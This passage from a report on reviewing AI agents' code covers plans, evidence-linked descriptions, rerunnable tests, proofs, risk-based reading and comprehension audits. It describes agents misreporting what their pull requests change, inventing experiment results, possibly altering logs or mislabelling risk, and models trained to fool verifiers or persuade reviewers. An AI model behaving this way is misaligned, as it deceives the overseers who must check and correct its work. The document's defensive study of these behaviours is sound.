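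Small changes make local defects, such as a wrong boundary check, easier to see, although reviewers in a study by di Biase and colleagues found no more defects when changes were split. *Pomona* (2026) describes a Bloomberg system that fixes code-quality problems and keeps its pull requests small by design. The first team to use it closed all 39 pull requests it received in three months, merging some and rejecting others. A team member started each one by hand, which limited the number. This is evidence that a team can keep up with small agent changes, but it doesn't show that the team finds more of the defects in them.

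Reviewers can also miss faults that span several changes in a stack. For example, one pull request might add a function that returns an order's total in cents, and a later one might print that total on an invoice as dollars. Each diff would look right by itself. The 233-line change in Baum and colleagues' experiment had 21 parts, which make 210 pairs. Splitting it into three changes of seven parts each would put the two parts of 147 pairs (70%) in different diffs. Testing the whole stack together helps, as does having one person read the places where its changes meet.

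### Approving a plan before the code

The agent can also write a short plan that lists what it will change, what it will leave alone and how it will check the result. A reviewer can then reject a bad approach before the agent writes any code. If the agent planned to fix the shop's download by skipping orders it can't write, the reviewer would see this in one line of the plan. If it planned to write a new quoting function, a colleague might mention `csv_field`.

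A plan doesn't show mistakes made in carrying it out. Sumner worked out a translation guide before the Bun port, but an agent still left a storage block at the wrong size. An agent may also depart from the plan, so somebody has to compare its work with the plan.

The idea of reviewing a design before the code is written is older than agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work by Parnas and Weiss, who wanted reviewers to take a more active part at that stage. Early design discussion now seems to be declining. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents said code authors discussed design with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed. (The paper's text gives 56% and 15%, but its table shows those figures for a different question.) Some teams now review the design and the code in one pull request, because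 an agent can build a prototype so quickly. Discarding a prototype wastes little effort, but the reviewer has to read more before finding out that the approach is wrong.

Some people want reviewers to read the prompt too. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests. Four treated the prompt as something to review, and two proposed letting outsiders submit prompts instead of code. A prompt records what somebody asked for, so it helps a reviewer judge the intent, but it doesn't record what the agent did.

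### Descriptions that point to the code

A useful description links each claim to something the reviewer can open. For the shop's download, it might look like this:

| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Names with commas and quotation marks stay intact | `csv_field`, and a test that exports and reads back Robert "Bob" Lee |
| The customer download has not changed | A comparison of the files produced before and after |
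| Large exports are no slower | Not checked |

The reviewer follows the link from each claim to its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This exposes claims without evidence, as well as skipped checks if the agent reports them. It doesn't expose changes that the agent's description leaves out, so the reviewer also needs a list of the changed files that no claim covers.

Agents' descriptions of their pull requests sometimes don't match the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%). In the 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand, 45.4% of the descriptions mentioned changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes it had made.

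The 1.7% figure is rough. In a sample that people had labelled, the automatic score found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and 74% of the mismatches it flagged were real. It compared features such as the length of the description and the types of file mentioned, so it could not verify specific claims like "handles quotation marks".

Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, but GitHub Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% and 82%. Some of the mismatches were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers can spot those easily, so a detailed, plausible description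 with one false claim is more dangerous.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that most of the agents' descriptions of their changes fit the code reasonably well. They can still be hard to use. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends that developers have agents explain the purpose and scope of the whole change, rather than just combine the messages attached to individual edits.

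### Evidence that a reviewer can rerun

An agent can attach the exact version of the code, the input data, the command it ran and the result, so that the reviewer or a server can rerun the command on a clean copy. For the shop, the evidence could be a test that uses a customer name containing a quotation mark, and that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Running the test on both versions matters because a test that also passes on the old code is no evidence of a fix.

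Rerunning an agent's tests and experiments exposes invented results, such as the experiments that Miyai and colleagues' system described but never ran. It is also safer than reading a log, which the agent may have altered. But a rerun doesn't show whether the agent chose the right test. If the agent wrongly believes that the program should delete quotation marks, its test will expect a name without them and will pass again when rerun, even though the program is wrong.

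Reviewers can reduce this problem by adding their own inputs. If 5% of realistic inputs break the program, a reviewer who tries ten at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one that does. There is also evidence that workflow records help auditors of research papers, which is another reason to attach more than a description.

### What reviewers say they want

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human work, compared with 23.8% for AI work. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases was 28.5% for human work and 55.2% for AI work. More respondents ran or inspected tests for AI-written code, but they were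 less willing to approve it on the basis of passing tests.

They were also stricter about doubts they couldn't resolve in time. For human work, 19.4% said they would block the change, compared with 43.9% for AI work. The survey then asked which two items would be most useful to receive with a pull request:

| Item | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
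| Steps to reproduce the fault, or tests written first | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Smaller, staged pull requests | 40.2% | 33.5% |
| Summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Statement that a person can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

The declines for reproduction steps and smaller changes were not statistically significant. Respondents chose two items, so the decline for intent doesn't mean they cared less about it. They may have used one of those choices on something they could take for granted with a human author.

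*Who Pays the Review Cost?* has the same number of respondents with the same backgrounds, so it appears to use the same survey rather than provide independent confirmation. In it, 64.9% of respondents said they would put off reviewing an AI-written pull request with a vague, generic description, and 51.0% would put off a very large one that the author had not clearly divided. Many wanted evidence suited to the change, such as a rollback plan for a database change.

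Respondents described what they think they do, and they were asked about AI work after human work, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. Their answers also can't show which evidence helps reviewers find defects.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proofs like those that mathematicians write in Lean can also cover some properties of a program. For those properties, the reviewer reads only the specification, which states what the agent has proved, and not the code. For the shop, it could be:

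for every list of orders x, read(write(x)) = x

This covers every possible name, including those nobody thought to test. It also rules out the shortcut of skipping difficult orders, because the skipped orders would be missing when the program read the file back.

The specification can still be wrong. If the agent wrote both functions, they might use a private format that the shop's spreadsheet program can't open, and the statement would still be true. So the reviewer has to check that "read" means an ordinary CSV reader. The agent could also assume that no name contains a quotation mark, which would make the proof easy but the result useless. A weaker specification, such as "the export never stops with an error", would allow a program that writes an empty file.

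A proof covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. For example, a specification that covered only valid programs would not have revealed that the C compiler accepted invalid ones. A proof also doesn't show whether the code is readable or the feature is worth having. Its guarantee follows from logic, so it needs no experiment. However, the detection rates for ordinary code review don't show how often people notice a faulty specification.

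### Reading where a defect could do most damage

A team can also decide what to read by comparing how much damage each hour of reading is likely to prevent:

value per hour = (chance of a defect × chance the reader finds it × damage) / hours of reading

Suppose a payments change takes two hours to read and has a 1% chance of a defect that would cost $500,000. A help page change takes five minutes to read and has a 20% chance of a defect that would cost $200. If the reader finds half of all defects, an hour on the payments change prevents $1,250 of damage on average, compared with $240 for an hour on help pages. The payments change deserves attention first, although it is much less likely to contain a defect.

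The agent can list the data, permissions and services that its change affects, but people or fixed rules should set the risk level. Reviewers already seem to apply more scrutiny to riskier changes. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 73.6% of respondents were likely to accept an AI-written cleanup without asking for more explanation if it passed its tests, but only 5.4% were likely to do the same for security-sensitive code.

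In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, says Anthropic divides its codebase by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Clinton says people also check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Staff must approve a new AI reviewer's comments until they trust it, and they test it by trying to insert malicious changes.

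The sample matters because some changes will end up in the wrong category. Clinton reports that the automatic checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. He also cites Intercom, a software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically and reports 35% less downtime from breaking changes. Other improvements could have caused that drop, and Anthropic sells the tools he describes.

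### Reading 300 lines of a 3,000-line change

Suppose the shop asks an agent to move all its downloads to one shared export function, and the resulting change has 3,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading it all would take seven and a half hours. The agent could instead separate the code that makes decisions from the parts that a computer can regenerate or compare:

| Part | Lines | Lines a person reads | What the team takes on trust |
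|---|---|---|---|
| Shared export function | 140 | 140 | The reader's judgement |
| Rules on who may download customer data | 60 | 60 | The reader's judgement |
| Script that replaces the old export calls | 40 | 40 | The reader's judgement |
| Calls that the script replaced | 1,760 | 20, chosen at random | The script also handled the other 1,740 correctly |
| Tests | 700 | 40, listing the cases | The test code really checks those cases |
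| Expected files, made with the old program | 300 | 0 | The old program's output was right |
| Total | 3,000 | 300 | |

A server reruns the script on the old code and rejects the change if the result differs from what the agent submitted, so the agent can't hide a manual edit among the 1,760 replaced lines. The server also uses the old program to recreate the expected files. Reading now takes 45 minutes.

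The pull request should state that nobody has read the other 2,700 lines and list the items in the last column of the table. It should also mention anything that no part of the review covers, such as whether the new function can export ten years of orders without running out of memory.

The sample of replaced calls is the weakest part. If 1% of them need different treatment, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one. The agent could group the calls by type so that the reader can look at an example of each unusual type.

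### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. One method is a prover-verifier game, in which one model writes solutions and another judges them. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, a small verifier learned to tell whether solutions to school maths problems were correct. A larger model was trained both as a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier kept learning from new attempts to fool it.

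People with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the model's training went on. However, training for checkability made the model solve fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed during training, while the other, a translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training and more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy. It leaves tests with human readers to future work, so it is still uncertain whether the solutions are easier for people to follow. It also acknowledges that the original loss may be partly due to provers in the ordinary game not reasoning before they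 wrote their proofs.

The translation has to be faithful as well as clear. If a program skips difficult orders but the translation describes it as writing every order, the reader will approve the wrong program. During training, developers can check solutions to school maths problems against known answers, but a 3,000-line code change usually has no known answer to check against.

### Comprehension audits

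The methods described so far make the work easier to understand, but don't check whether anybody has understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would study a piece of work, such as an experiment, a change to how a model is trained, or a system built through hundreds of pull requests, and then question the people who directed it and accepted its results.

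The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The staff get too little notice to learn the material for the occasion. They can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No one person has to know everything, but somebody must be able to explain each important aspect. The required depth varies:

| Required understanding | Aspects of the work |
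|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team reached its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of an AI model, root causes of its behaviour |

The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the staff show that they understand the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to roll back affected releases. Staff could appeal, and a failure should not affect anyone's performance review.

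Auditors would examine only a sample. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues' calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the chance with 17 audits at the 25% failure rate would fall to about 90%.

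The audits have been proposed but not tried. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature and suggest a pilot in which a failure would not block any release. Staff might study in advance, and auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or access might be reluctant to fail it. Short notice and outside oversight should help. An audit also tests a team's understanding of its design rather than the design's correctness, and a team that understands its design can still have missed a defect.

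Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to check work more carefully if they may have to explain it. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions did more checking.

### Work that persuades without being sound

Rewarding agents for work that reviewers find easy to approve could teach the agents to persuade reviewers rather than make the work easier to check, as happened with Wen and colleagues' model. In the 2024 prover-verifier game, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions during training, so training a model to persuade can make its errors harder for people to see.

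Warning reviewers that AI wrote the code may not help much. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labeling each change as written by a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

Descriptions and plans offer little protection, because the agent writes them and can easily make them fluent. Splitting a change is only slightly safer, since an agent could divide a bad change into pieces that each look harmless. Risk-based reading is more resistant to persuasion if people or fixed rules set the categories, but an agent that could label its own changes "low risk" could easily avoid close review.

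A reviewer who reruns the agent's tests can catch false results, but has to add inputs the agent didn't choose to guard against a convenient choice of test. A machine-checked proof offers the strongest protection for the property it covers, because a convincing explanation can't sway the checker, though the agent can still persuade a person to accept a weak specification. In a comprehension audit, staff have to answer without the agent, but they may repeat a persuasive, wrong explanation they learned from it, and the auditors may not notice unless they examine the work themselves. A reviewer can therefore use the agent's account to decide where to look, but should base approval on checks whose results the agent can't write.
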